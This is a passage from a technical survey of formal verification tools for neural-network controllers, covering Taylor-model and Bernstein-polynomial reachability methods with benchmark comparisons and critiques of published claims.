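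Symbolic remainders avoid this by storing the original box and multiplying the matrices before doing the interval calculation. The hidden layer's matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer's matrix is (1, 1), so their product is (1, 0). Applying this product to the box gives ±r.

For curved activation functions, the tool splits each polynomial into its linear part and the rest. Let Qᵢ be the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients in layer i, Wᵢ the weight matrix and Jᵢ the new remainder that the layer adds. If I is the remainder of the network's input, the remainder after three layers is

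J₃ + Q₃W₃J₂ + Q₃W₃Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₃W₃Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I.

The tool computes each matrix product before applying it to an interval. It still uses interval arithmetic for the nonlinear terms, and their contribution is part of Jᵢ. If the polynomials are nearly linear, these terms are small.

Huang and colleagues adapted the method from the Flow\* option of the same name. Within a network, the number of matrix products grows with the square of the number of layers. Controllers rarely have more than five layers, so the extra work is small, and tighter remainders often save more time later than the method adds.

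### Run times against ReachNN\* and Verisig 2.0

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on the 24 controllers from the ReachNN benchmarks and on four harder problems. POLAR, Verisig 2.0 and Sherlock each ran on a single processor core, and ReachNN\* also had a graphics processor. The table gives some of the times in seconds. A dash means the tool does not support that kind of controller.

| Problem (state variables) | Network | POLAR | ReachNN\* | Verisig 2.0 |
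|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 (2) | sigmoid | 23 | 73 | 70 |
| Plant 2 (2) | tanh | 3 | 75 | Unknown |
| Plant 2 (2) | ReLU and tanh | 2 | Unknown | – |
| Plant 5 (3) | ReLU | 5 | 117 | – |
| Plant 5 (3) | tanh | 31 | Unknown | 265 |
| Plant 6 (4) | sigmoid | 30 | 13,350 | 121 |
| Cruise control (6) | tanh | 312 | Unknown | 5,045 |
| Attitude control (6) | sigmoid | 194 | – | Unknown |
| Quadrotor (12) | sigmoid | 1,271 | – | Unknown |

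POLAR returned a conclusive result on all 28 problems. ReachNN\* returned Unknown for four of the 24 older controllers, and Verisig 2.0 returned Unknown for one of the twelve it could handle. ReachNN\* could not be run on three of the harder problems because it supports only controllers with a single output.

The paper reports that POLAR was on average 8 times and at most 71 times faster than the next-fastest tool. A few extreme cases raise this average considerably, and the median factor calculated from the published times is about 3.6. The factor of 71 comes from the sixth plant's mixed controller, for which ReachNN\* ran out of memory and had to run on another machine. On the same plant's ReLU controller, Sherlock took 35 seconds and POLAR took 19.

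Settings can change running times as much as the choice of tool does. According to Wang and colleagues, the single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU. But the cruise controller took 312 seconds in the earlier paper and 4.5 seconds in the later one, although both papers describe the same processor. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool separately for each problem, which probably explains most of the difference.

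### Twelve state variables

The quadrotor problem shows what the neuron-by-neuron approach made possible. The state consists of three position coordinates, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons and updates its three outputs every 0.1 seconds. Each position coordinate and velocity starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the angles and rotation rates start at zero. The proof must show that the altitude is between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control steps.

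POLAR finished in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours on the first three control steps, and its remainders for the controller's output reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. NNV, a tool that encloses the network's outputs in geometric sets, ran out of memory in the first step.

To find out which technique was responsible, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders switched on or off, for starting boxes of different sizes. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 steps, using Taylor models of order 4. The last column shows how often the full version chose a Bernstein polynomial.

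| Half-width of starting box | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both | Bernstein chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 | 0.07% |
| 0.4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0.037 | 3.25% |

For the three smaller boxes, symbolic remainders shrink the remainder by a factor of five to eight, while Bernstein polynomials alone reduce it by only 4 to 6 percent. For the largest box, only the combination succeeds, with Bernstein polynomials used at about 310 of the 9,600 neuron evaluations. The remainder, 0.037, is almost a third of the goal's width.

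Across all the settings tested, POLAR chose Bernstein polynomials for fewer than 10 percent of neurons. The share rose when remainders were large. On narrow intervals the two kinds of polynomial are about equally accurate, but the formula for the Taylor error gives a tighter bound than the sampling used for the Bernstein error. POLAR therefore favors Taylor expansions partly because of how it bounds the Bernstein error. The test network had no ReLU neurons, which have no Taylor expansion at zero.

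POLAR also verified quadrotor controllers with up to five layers and up to 200 neurons per layer, using a starting box with a half-width of 0.05. The running time rose much faster with the size of the starting box than with the size of the network.

### POLAR-Express and six other tools

In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that pass only the range of the network's output to the plant from those that also pass the output's dependence on the state. To test the first approach, they connected Flow\* to α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, through intervals. The combination returned Unknown for all but two controllers, even though α,β-CROWN bounded each network's outputs fairly tightly. This confirms that tight output ranges are not enough without the dependence on the state.

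POLAR-Express produced a conclusive result for every problem. It analysed the quadrotor in 529 seconds with 12 threads and 1,007 seconds with one. Extra threads did not speed up the analysis of small networks. Analysing the first plant's ReLU controller took 0.17 seconds with one thread and 0.62 seconds with 12, because coordinating the threads took longer than the calculation.

JuliaReach's flowpipes for the quadrotor diverged after 25 steps. CORA finished, but its computed sets failed to contain the simulated trajectories, which cannot happen in a sound analysis. The choice of tool was less clear on other problems. CORA took 1.9 seconds on the attitude controller and POLAR-Express took 8.6. RINO was also fast on small plants, but it slowed down on larger ones and stopped three times because of division-by-zero errors.

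Six tools, including POLAR-Express, returned No for the fourth plant's sigmoid and tanh controllers, although ReachNN and the original Verisig had proved in 2019 that these controllers reach their goal. The results may not conflict, because in the POLAR tests Huang and colleagues checked whether the system was in the goal at the last control step, while ReachNN\* can return Yes if the system is there at any moment before the time limit.

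According to Wang and colleagues, the main limits on scaling to larger problems are the number of state variables, the length of each control step and the number of steps. More state variables make the polynomials longer, and longer steps or more of them make it harder to preserve the dependence on the starting state.

### The tools in use in 2026

POLAR entered the yearly competition in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, 2022). Its entry was the first to use the exact ReLU remainder. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues reported in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that returning tools had become up to ten times faster, so the running times from 2023 are no longer a reliable guide to the competing tools.

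CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026, on the same 12 problems as the year before. One of the problems has the same starting box and goal as ReachNN's sixth plant. POLAR, Verisig and BERN-NN, which carries Bernstein coefficients through the network, did not take part. Sasaki and colleagues describe how the four participating tools enclose a network.

| Tool | Enclosure of the network | Plant |
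|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, layer by layer, with automatic refinement of neurons | Set-based reachability for linear and nonlinear systems |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds, with splitting of the state space | Taylor models from Flow\* |
| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models |

Polynomial zonotopes are sets described by polynomials in shared variables, and ordinary zonotopes are the linear case. Three of the four tools therefore use linear enclosures of the network. A line fits a neuron's activation function less closely than a higher-degree polynomial, but graphics processors can handle many linear bounds at once, and a tool can use the time saved to split the starting set.

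The competition does not rank the tools, and they do not all solve quite the same problem. In immrax's model, for example, the network updates the control input continuously instead of holding it constant during each control step.

In robotics, speed matters even more, because a planner may have to compute reachable sets while the robot moves. In 2026, Shen and Chou, in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, joined Taylor models to the linear bound propagation of CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN. Their basic Taylor model has the form

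c + Az + I,

where c is a constant vector, A a matrix, z the starting state together with time, and I the remainder. A second version adds a limited set of quadratic terms. The size of the model grows with the square of the number of state variables, and its fixed shape suits a graphics processor.

CROWN normally gives lower and upper linear bounds with different slopes. Shen and Chou require the slopes to be equal, so that the two bounds form a linear Taylor model. They also pass the incoming remainder to CROWN as an extra input, so bound propagation tracks it through the network much as symbolic remainders do. CROWN works backwards from the output and takes later layers into account when it bounds a neuron, whereas POLAR works forwards and encloses each layer before moving to the next.

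Shen and Chou write that earlier tools, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically join the network and the plant through intervals. That description does not match POLAR, which passes Taylor models through every layer. Sasaki and colleagues also describe CROWN-Reach differently, as combining its linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically.

The largest test involved six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The tool took 0.198 seconds to compute 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each, compared with 0.140 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true overestimate is probably a little smaller. It is unclear whether a neural controller steered the six quadrotors, so the test may be better evidence of how the tool handles large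 plants than of how it handles large networks.

The linear form loses accuracy over long periods. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the sampled volume over the standard period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42 percent of runs in which the computed sets became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of failed runs to 24 percent.

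### Comparing the network and its polynomial version directly

A network in which polynomials replace all the activation functions is itself a polynomial. POLAR multiplies it out and moves the high-order terms into the remainder. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, keep the layers separate and bound the difference between the original network and the polynomial one by analyzing both at once, a technique called differential verification. They use polynomials because they want to run networks on encrypted data, and their encryption scheme can add and multiply encrypted numbers but cannot apply functions such as ReLU.

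Let Δ be the difference between the polynomial network and the original after some layer. Both networks have the same weights W and constants, so before the next activation function the difference is WΔ. If y is now the input to a neuron of the polynomial network and D is that neuron's entry of WΔ, the difference after activation is

q(y) − σ(y − D) = [q(y) − σ(y)] + [σ(y) − σ(y − D)],

where σ is the activation function and q its polynomial. The first bracket lies between −ε and ε. The second is D multiplied by a slope of σ, so bounds on that slope limit how much of the earlier difference passes through. Kern and colleagues turn these facts into linear bounds and carry them through the network with zonotopes.

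Bounding the two networks separately gives a much looser error bound than tracking their difference. On the unit square, max(x₁, x₂) ranges from 0 to 1, and its degree-2 polynomial version ranges from 0.125 to 1.125, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 1.125. Tracking the difference through the network gives a bound of 0.125, because only one neuron has changed and its error reaches the output unaltered.

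Each neuron's interval must cover its inputs in the polynomial network as well as the original, because errors in early layers can push later inputs beyond their original range. Outside its interval, a polynomial quickly grows without bound. In one image classifier with intervals estimated from data, Kern and colleagues found small rotations and disturbances that pushed neuron inputs outside the intervals for 46.7 percent of test images. With guaranteed intervals, no inputs fell outside.

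They fitted the polynomials with the Remez algorithm, an iterative search for the best polynomial of a given degree. The table compares the guaranteed error bounds for networks using ReLU and networks using GELU, a smooth function of similar shape.

| Network | Degree | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data, 64 and 32 neurons | 27 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 119 | 2.93 | 0.00031 |
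| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| Colour photographs, smaller network | 247 | 49.1 | 0.93 |
| Colour photographs, larger network | 247 | 111 | 18.6 |

Polynomials converge slowly to ReLU because of its kink, and the errors grow from layer to layer. For the larger photograph classifier, the error bound with ReLU is more than three times the range of outputs seen on the data. The true error must usually be far smaller, because the polynomial version classified 76.31 percent of images correctly, compared with 76.30 percent for the original.

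Giving each neuron a polynomial for its own interval, as POLAR does, instead of using one shared polynomial per layer also reduced the guaranteed error at high degrees, by a factor of at least 4.7 on one network and at least 18 on another.

Kern and colleagues did not test controllers. Composing two layers of degree-27 polynomials gives a total degree of 729, so a flowpipe program such as Flow\* would have to truncate the result rather than multiply it out in full. The lesson about smoothness carries over to control, so on narrow intervals a GELU controller should be much easier to approximate with polynomials than a ReLU controller whose neurons switch between inactive and active.

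## Carrying Bernstein coefficients through a whole network

POLAR uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's input, and any excess width in that interval makes the neuron's polynomial less accurate. Some other tools compute the interval from a polynomial's Bernstein coefficients, which usually makes it narrower. These tools keep every polynomial in Bernstein form from the first layer to the last, so the coefficients are always available.

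### A polynomial's range from its coefficients

Every polynomial q of degree at most d can take exactly one form

q(x) = Σ cₖ · b(k, d, x), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where the b's are the binomial weights of the Bernstein construction and c₀, …, c_d are the Bernstein coefficients of q. Each value of q on the interval is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest of them, a property called range enclosure. With several inputs there is one coefficient per grid point, and the same argument applies.

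On the interval from 0 to 1, the degree-2 Bernstein coefficients of a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² are a₀, a₀ + a₁/2 and a₀ + a₁ + a₂. For q(x) = x² − 0.6x they are 0, −0.3 and 0.4, so q lies between −0.3 and 0.4. The true range runs from −0.09, at x = 0.3, to 0.4. The first and last coefficients always equal q(0) and q(1), so the upper bound, which is the last coefficient, is exact. Interval arithmetic on the separate powers gives a much wider range, from −0.6 to 1.

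The coefficients differ from the values of q on the grid, which are 0, −0.05 and 0.4. Using the grid values would give −0.05 as a lower bound, which is invalid because it is above the true minimum. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) gives the grid-value formula as its definition, but the additions and multiplications in its tool produce the exact coefficients that range enclosure needs.

Splitting the interval tightens the range. De Casteljau's algorithm finds the coefficients on each half by repeatedly averaging neighbouring coefficients. From 0, −0.3 and 0.4, the first round of averages gives −0.15 and 0.05, and the second gives −0.05. The left half's coefficients are the first original coefficient followed by the first number from each round (0, −0.15, −0.05). The right half's coefficients are the last number from each round, starting with the second round, followed by the last original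 coefficient (−0.05, 0.05, 0.4). The next table shows the result of repeatedly halving the piece with the lowest coefficient.

| Splits | Lower bound | Distance below the true minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.09375 | 0.00375 |

Each split reduces the distance by a factor of about four on average. A split at any other point uses weighted averages, so the algorithm can restrict a polynomial to any smaller interval. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) notes that this takes a number of operations proportional to d², and proves that splitting never loosens a bound, because every new coefficient is an average of old ones.

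### BERN-NN: an upper and a lower polynomial for every neuron

POLAR encloses a neuron's output with one polynomial and an interval. BERN-NN bounds the output with two polynomials in the network's inputs, one never below it and one never above it. BERN-NN handles only ReLU networks. It takes these steps for each neuron.

1. Combine the polynomials from the previous layer into an upper polynomial for the neuron's input. Positive weights multiply upper polynomials and negative weights multiply lower ones. The lower polynomial uses the opposite choice.
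2. Take the smallest coefficient of the lower polynomial and the largest coefficient of the upper one. The neuron's input lies between these two numbers, a and b.
3. If a < 0 < b, build the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU on [a, b], which is never below ReLU. Subtracting its value at zero gives a polynomial that is never above ReLU, by the same fact that gives POLAR-Express its exact remainder.
4. Substitute the input's upper polynomial into the upper one for ReLU, and the input's lower polynomial into the lower one.

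The fourth step is sound because ReLU never decreases. To multiply two polynomials in Bernstein form, the tool multiplies each coefficient by its binomial number C(d, k), multiplies the polynomials as if these were ordinary coefficients, and divides the resulting coefficients by the binomial numbers of the new degree. For example, x has coefficients 0 and 1, 1 − x has 1 and 0, and their product has 0, 1/2 and 0. To add polynomials of different degrees, the tool first raises the lower degree to match the higher. These steps are additions and multiplications on large arrays, which suit a graphics processor.

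For the maximum of two inputs on the unit square, only the neuron with input x₁ − x₂ needs an approximation. At degree 2 the upper polynomial is x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)²/4, and the lower one is 0.25 less. The upper polynomial's coefficients run from 0.25 to 1.25 and the lower one's from 0 to 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1.25, compared with a true range of 0 to 1.

A tool can make a Taylor model for Flow\* from the average of the upper and lower polynomials, with half the largest coefficient of their difference as the error bound. For the max network this gives ±0.125, the same error bound as POLAR. However, Fatnassi and Yamamoto bound networks only on fixed boxes and do not test a complete control loop.

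The gap between the two polynomials at a neuron's input is the sum of the previous layer's gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. So when the same error reaches a neuron along two paths with opposite signs, the two contributions add instead of cancelling. POLAR's symbolic remainders allow some of this cancellation.

The degree is a bigger problem because each hidden layer multiplies it by the degree of the ReLU polynomial. Three hidden layers with ReLU polynomials of degree 2 produce degree 8 in every input, which requires 9⁴ = 6,561 coefficients for four inputs and about 280 billion for twelve. To limit this growth, BERN-NN can replace its polynomials with linear bounds after a chosen number of layers, but this loses some accuracy.

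### How tight the enclosure of one ReLU is

Fatnassi and Yamamoto compare methods by the area between the upper and lower bounds of ReLU on [−6, 10]. BERN-NN's area is 37.5 at degree 2, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8. They list an area of 80 for each of the two linear alternatives, a triangle and a pair of parallel lines.

The correct areas are smaller. The triangle has corners at (−6, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 10), so its area is 30. The parallel lines are 3.75 apart over a width of 16, so the area between them is 60. BERN-NN's region is therefore larger than the triangle at degree 2 and only slightly smaller at degree 3. However, a tool that carries a single lower line cannot use the whole triangle, and the best such line, y = x, gives an area of 48.

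### BERN-NN-IBF: less memory and a better lower polynomial

The coefficients of a polynomial in n inputs fill an n-dimensional array, which soon exceeds a graphics processor's memory. Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, in *BERN-NN-IBF*, store each term of the polynomial separately, as one short row of coefficients per input. They call this the implicit Bernstein form. Their example is

p(x₁, x₂) = x₁³x₂² − 30x₁x₂, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 2 and 4.

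The first term becomes the rows (1, 2, 4, 8) and (4, 8, 16), and the second becomes (−30, −40, −50, −60) and (2, 3, 4). Each coefficient of p is the sum, over both terms, of an entry in the term's first row times an entry in its second. With two inputs this saves no storage, since the rows have 14 entries and the full array has 12. With twelve inputs at degree 3, each term takes 48 numbers, while the full array has 16.8 million.

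Memory now grows with the number of terms, which can also grow quickly. Adding two polynomials joins their lists of terms, and multiplying them produces a term for every pair. In the worst case memory use again grows exponentially, but Fatnassi and colleagues did not see this in their tests.

With 10 GB of memory on one graphics processor, BERN-NN ran out of memory at 6 inputs on random five-layer networks with 25 neurons per hidden layer, while the new version reached 25 inputs. With 20 GB, the limits were 8 inputs for BERN-NN and 47 for the new version.

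Finding the smallest and largest coefficients still requires checking every entry of the full array. The new version saves memory by computing the entries one at a time without storing them, but the number of steps is still exponential in the number of inputs. When all inputs are positive, Fatnassi and colleagues use a shortcut that they describe as evaluating only two points of the array. If these are the first and last entries, the shortcut is unsound. In their example, these entries are −56 and −112, but p is about −126.5 at x₁ = 1.6, x₂ = 4. Adding the smallest value of each term separately would be sound, but it gives a lower bound of −236.

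The second change concerns the lower polynomial for ReLU. On an interval from a < 0 to b > 0, Fatnassi and colleagues look for the quadratic that stays below ReLU and leaves the smallest area between them. The solution is one of three functions: zero, z, or

(z² − az)/(b − a).

A short calculation with their formulas shows that the quadratic is best if neither side of zero is more than twice as long as the other. Otherwise the best choice is a straight line, z if the positive side is longer and zero if the negative side is. One case of their printed soundness proof contains a sign error, but the claim is true because a convex quadratic that is at or below ReLU at a, 0 and b is also at or below it everywhere between a and b.

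On [−6, 10], the new lower polynomial reduces the degree-2 area from 37.5 to 26.7, which is now smaller than the triangle's. For the max network, the area between ReLU and its lower polynomial falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The average gap over the box shrinks, but the largest gap between the upper and lower polynomials is still 0.25, at x₁ = x₂, so a Taylor model made from them has the same error bound as before.

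### Tightness and running time on controllers

Both papers use six ReLU controllers from the POLAR benchmarks and boxes with sides 2 to 6 long, far larger than ReachNN's starting boxes, whose sides were at most 0.2. The comparisons include α-CROWN and symbolic interval analysis (SIA), a simpler linear method.

Fatnassi and Yamamoto define tightness as the average gap between the upper and lower bounds. With degree-2 polynomials for ReLU, BERN-NN's average gaps were 1.1 to 1.6 times smaller than SIA's, and smaller than α-CROWN's on five of the six controllers. POLAR's were 5 to 23 times larger than BERN-NN's, but POLAR was faster. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the bounds are "orders of magnitude tighter" than those of linear methods.

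Fatnassi and colleagues instead measure the width of the output interval divided by the volume of the input box. The next table lists their results, with times in seconds.

| Controller (inputs, hidden neurons) | SIA | α-CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF | Time, BERN-NN | Time, BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2, 40) | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 2 (2, 40) | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
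| 3 (2, 40) | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 4 (3, 40) | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 5 (3, 200) | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 | 18.37 | 7.66 |
| 6 (4, 60) | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 | 1.34 | 0.54 |

BERN-NN-IBF gives the tightest bounds on only three of the six controllers, although Fatnassi and colleagues write that it "invariably provided the most accurate bounds". Its bounds are 8 to 33 percent smaller than SIA's on all six, and it is about two to three times faster than BERN-NN. SIA takes only about 0.01 seconds, so a tool could split the box into many pieces and run SIA on each in the time BERN-NN-IBF takes to run once.

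By this measure, the original BERN-NN is looser than SIA on four of the six controllers, which casts doubt on the earlier comparison. SIA's figures for controllers 1, 3 and 5 are almost identical in the two papers (53.38 and 53.39 for controller 5), although the papers define tightness differently. The 2022 figures for BERN-NN and for its competitors may therefore not measure the same thing.

BERN-NN computed bounds for random networks with more than 1,000 neurons, in layers of 100, in less than two minutes on one GPU. Fatnassi and colleagues also tested 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers. On all ten specifications, their tool was faster than α-CROWN and gave tighter bounds.

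### Networks with Bernstein polynomials as activation functions

BERN-NN has to approximate ReLU because ReLU is not a polynomial. DeepBern-Nets, published by Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry in 2024, avoid this approximation by using polynomial activation functions. Each neuron's activation function is in Bernstein form on a fixed interval [l, u], and training adjusts its coefficients together with the weights.

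To bound such a network, a tool computes an interval that contains a neuron's input and uses de Casteljau's algorithm to restrict the activation polynomial to that interval. The smallest and largest of the new coefficients bound the neuron's output, and the tool moves on to the next layer. For example, the activation (1 + z²)/2 has the coefficients 1, 0 and 1 on [−1, 1]. These coefficients give a range of 0 to 1, although the true range is 0.5 to 1. If the input is known to lie in [0, 1], the restricted coefficients are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which give the exact range of 0.5 to 1.

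The activation is already a polynomial, so it adds no approximation error. The remaining error comes from the ranges, because a range read from coefficients can be too wide, as in the example, and intervals don't capture the dependence between neurons.

Each polynomial's input has to stay within the interval [l, u], because the polynomial can grow rapidly outside it. Albool and Shoukry train image classifiers with degree-9 activations on [−5, 5] and add a penalty whenever a neuron's input leaves that interval. One of their two training methods also computes worst-case output intervals and penalizes wide ones. This method needed different settings for different network widths and data sets. The activations add only about 4,000 of the 113,810 parameters in a classifier with four layers of 100 neurons.

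The effect on accuracy is less clear. Albool and Shoukry's classifiers reached at least 96.6 percent on handwritten digits, 88.9 percent on traffic signs and 48.2 percent on small colour photographs. Albool and Shoukry did not train ReLU networks of the same size, so these figures don't show how using polynomials affects accuracy. Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in *Bern2Edge* (2026) for nine small networks on three data sets, and the Bernstein versions were more accurate in every case, by 0.25 to 2.12 percentage points. These networks were not trained for tight bounds, and such training could still reduce accuracy.

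None of this helps with a controller already trained with ReLU or tanh. The user would have to train a Bernstein network to imitate it, and a proof about the imitation does not cover the original. Retraining to lower the Lipschitz constant has the same limitation.

### BernBRS: which inputs lead to a given output

Reachability analysis usually computes the possible outputs from a set of inputs. Albool and Shoukry do the reverse for DeepBern-Nets, computing the set of inputs that lead to a target set of outputs. Their tool, BernBRS, returns an inner set containing only inputs that lead to the target and an outer set containing all such inputs.

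The tool encloses each activation between two parallel lines. It subtracts the line through the activation's end points and uses the Bernstein coefficients of the remainder to find how far the two lines must lie from that line. Working backwards from the output, it combines these lines into linear bounds U and L on each condition that defines the target. The lines keep much of the dependence that plain intervals lose, but they reintroduce an approximation error at each activation. This error is roughly proportional to the square of the width of the neuron's interval.

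Because all the lines are parallel, the gap between U and L is exactly a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the distance between the neuron's lines multiplied by how strongly the neuron affects the output. BernBRS uses this sum to decide whether to split the input box or some of the neurons' intervals. When it cuts p neurons' intervals into three, it cuts them one at a time and keeps the earlier neurons in the central parts of their intervals. This produces at most 2p + 1 pieces, whereas cutting all the intervals independently would produce 3ᵖ.

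Albool and Shoukry prove that, at whatever point the computation stops, the inner set lies within the true set and the true set lies within the outer one, assuming exact arithmetic. They measured rather than proved how close the sets come to the true set. In 859 runs on random networks with two inputs, they found no violation of these inclusions on a fine grid. With up to 32,000 pieces, the ratio of the smaller volume to the larger reached 0.90 when each set was compared with the true set.

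The image classifiers had 784 or 3,072 inputs and up to 2.3 million parameters. The table shows results for networks with four hidden layers on boxes that allow each pixel to change by 8/255. An inner ratio of 1 would mean the inner set is exact. About half of each box leads to the target, so an outer ratio near 0.5 means the outer set excludes almost nothing.

| Data and training | Inner, width 100 | Outer, width 100 | Inner, width 500 | Outer, width 500 |
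|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, limited slopes | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Digits, worst-case loss | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, limited slopes | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Photographs, worst-case loss | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Each run took at most 176 seconds. Limiting the slopes of the activations worked better on the wide networks than training against worst-case intervals. A baseline using CROWN's linear bounds found no inner set in any of 108 runs and returned the whole box as the outer set in 105 of them. Albool and Shoukry had to write this baseline themselves because the published versions of PREMAP and INVPROP, two stronger competitors, handle only ReLU.

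Albool and Shoukry also analysed a DeepBern-Net controller with 128 hidden neurons for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. They approximated the robot's motion by a linear model at each time step and merged up to 20 steps of controller and model into one network with 40 layers. For five recorded falls, BernBRS computed which nearby states would also lead to a fall up to one second later. The guarantee covers the linear model, and no theorem bounds the difference between that model and the simulator. As a check, they replayed states in the simulator.

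In the second case study, which shows the limits of imitation, Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to replace the last block of TinyBERT, a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The two models gave the same label to 99.2 percent of the test sentences. In 43 sentences, they then replaced one word with others that have similar representations, making 6,321 replacements in all. BernBRS proved that the Bernstein network keeps its label for 6,320 of them. TinyBERT kept its label for all 6,321, but that result covers only the words tested.

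### RampoNN: finding faults in control programs

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses DeepBern-Nets to model the plant, while the controller is ordinary software with if-then branches. A program with four branches that runs 30 times has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences of branches. RampoNN searches for those that can lead to a violation.

RampoNN first computes the range of control inputs that each branch can produce. It then builds a tree of branch sequences and passes the sets of possible states through the plant network. A second network scores how far each trajectory is from violating the specification. If the lowest possible score is above zero, RampoNN discards that sequence and all its continuations. It sends the remaining sequences to S-TaLiRo, which searches for a violation by simulation. A tree in which every node has k branches has kᴴ leaves after H steps,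 so the saving depends on discarding sequences early, although Tsujio and colleagues write that the tree makes the problem linear in the number of steps.

The scoring network uses minimum and maximum operations, which RampoNN builds from the identity

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2

with a Bernstein polynomial in place of the absolute value. At degree 2 on the unit square, this is the same function as BERN-NN's upper polynomial for the max network, with the same largest error of 0.25. At degree 100 the error is still about 0.04. The polynomial is never below the absolute value, so the approximate minimum is never above the true one. For a requirement such as "the water level never exceeds 8", which needs only minimums, the approximation therefore cannot make an unsafe sequence look safe.

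The plant network weakens the safety guarantee. Tsujio and colleagues train it on simulation data and assume a given upper bound on its prediction error. A "safe" verdict is a proof only if that bound holds, and testing the network on sample trajectories cannot guarantee that it does. When S-TaLiRo finds a violation, the simulated trajectory itself is the evidence.

The RampoNN paper uses a water tank and a car engine as test cases. For the tank, it also includes ReLU models bounded with α-CROWN. With 33,921 parameters, the computed set was 324 percent larger than the one found by sampling, and with 791,553 parameters it was 6,935 percent larger. The paper reports tighter sets and lower prediction errors for DeepBern-Nets, and that RampoNN shortened the search for faults by up to 98.27 percent in its tests.

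### Bern2Edge: small devices

Bern2Edge runs the same kind of network on cheap hardware. Gamal El-Din and colleagues train a small Bernstein network to imitate a large one and store each activation function as a table of 50 values. The device looks up the two nearest values and interpolates between them, so a higher polynomial degree does not slow the computation.

On the AMD KV260, a programmable chip, the resulting network had up to 99.8 percent less delay and 95.2 percent less on-chip memory use than an 8-bit version of the large network, with accuracy within half a percentage point. Much of that gain comes from its smaller size, since Bernstein and ReLU networks of the same size differed in delay by at most four clock cycles.

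These figures are all measurements. For a network with 256 hidden neurons, the tables changed the predicted class for 0.08 percent of test samples, so a proof about the polynomial network does not automatically apply to the device. A bound on the difference between the two would be easy to compute. For a degree-3 activation with coefficients c₀ to c₃, the interpolation error is at most about 0.0003 times the larger of |c₀ − 2c₁ + c₂| and |c₁ − 2c₂ + c₃|. A verifier could add this bound at every neuron, along with one for the rounding in the device's arithmetic.
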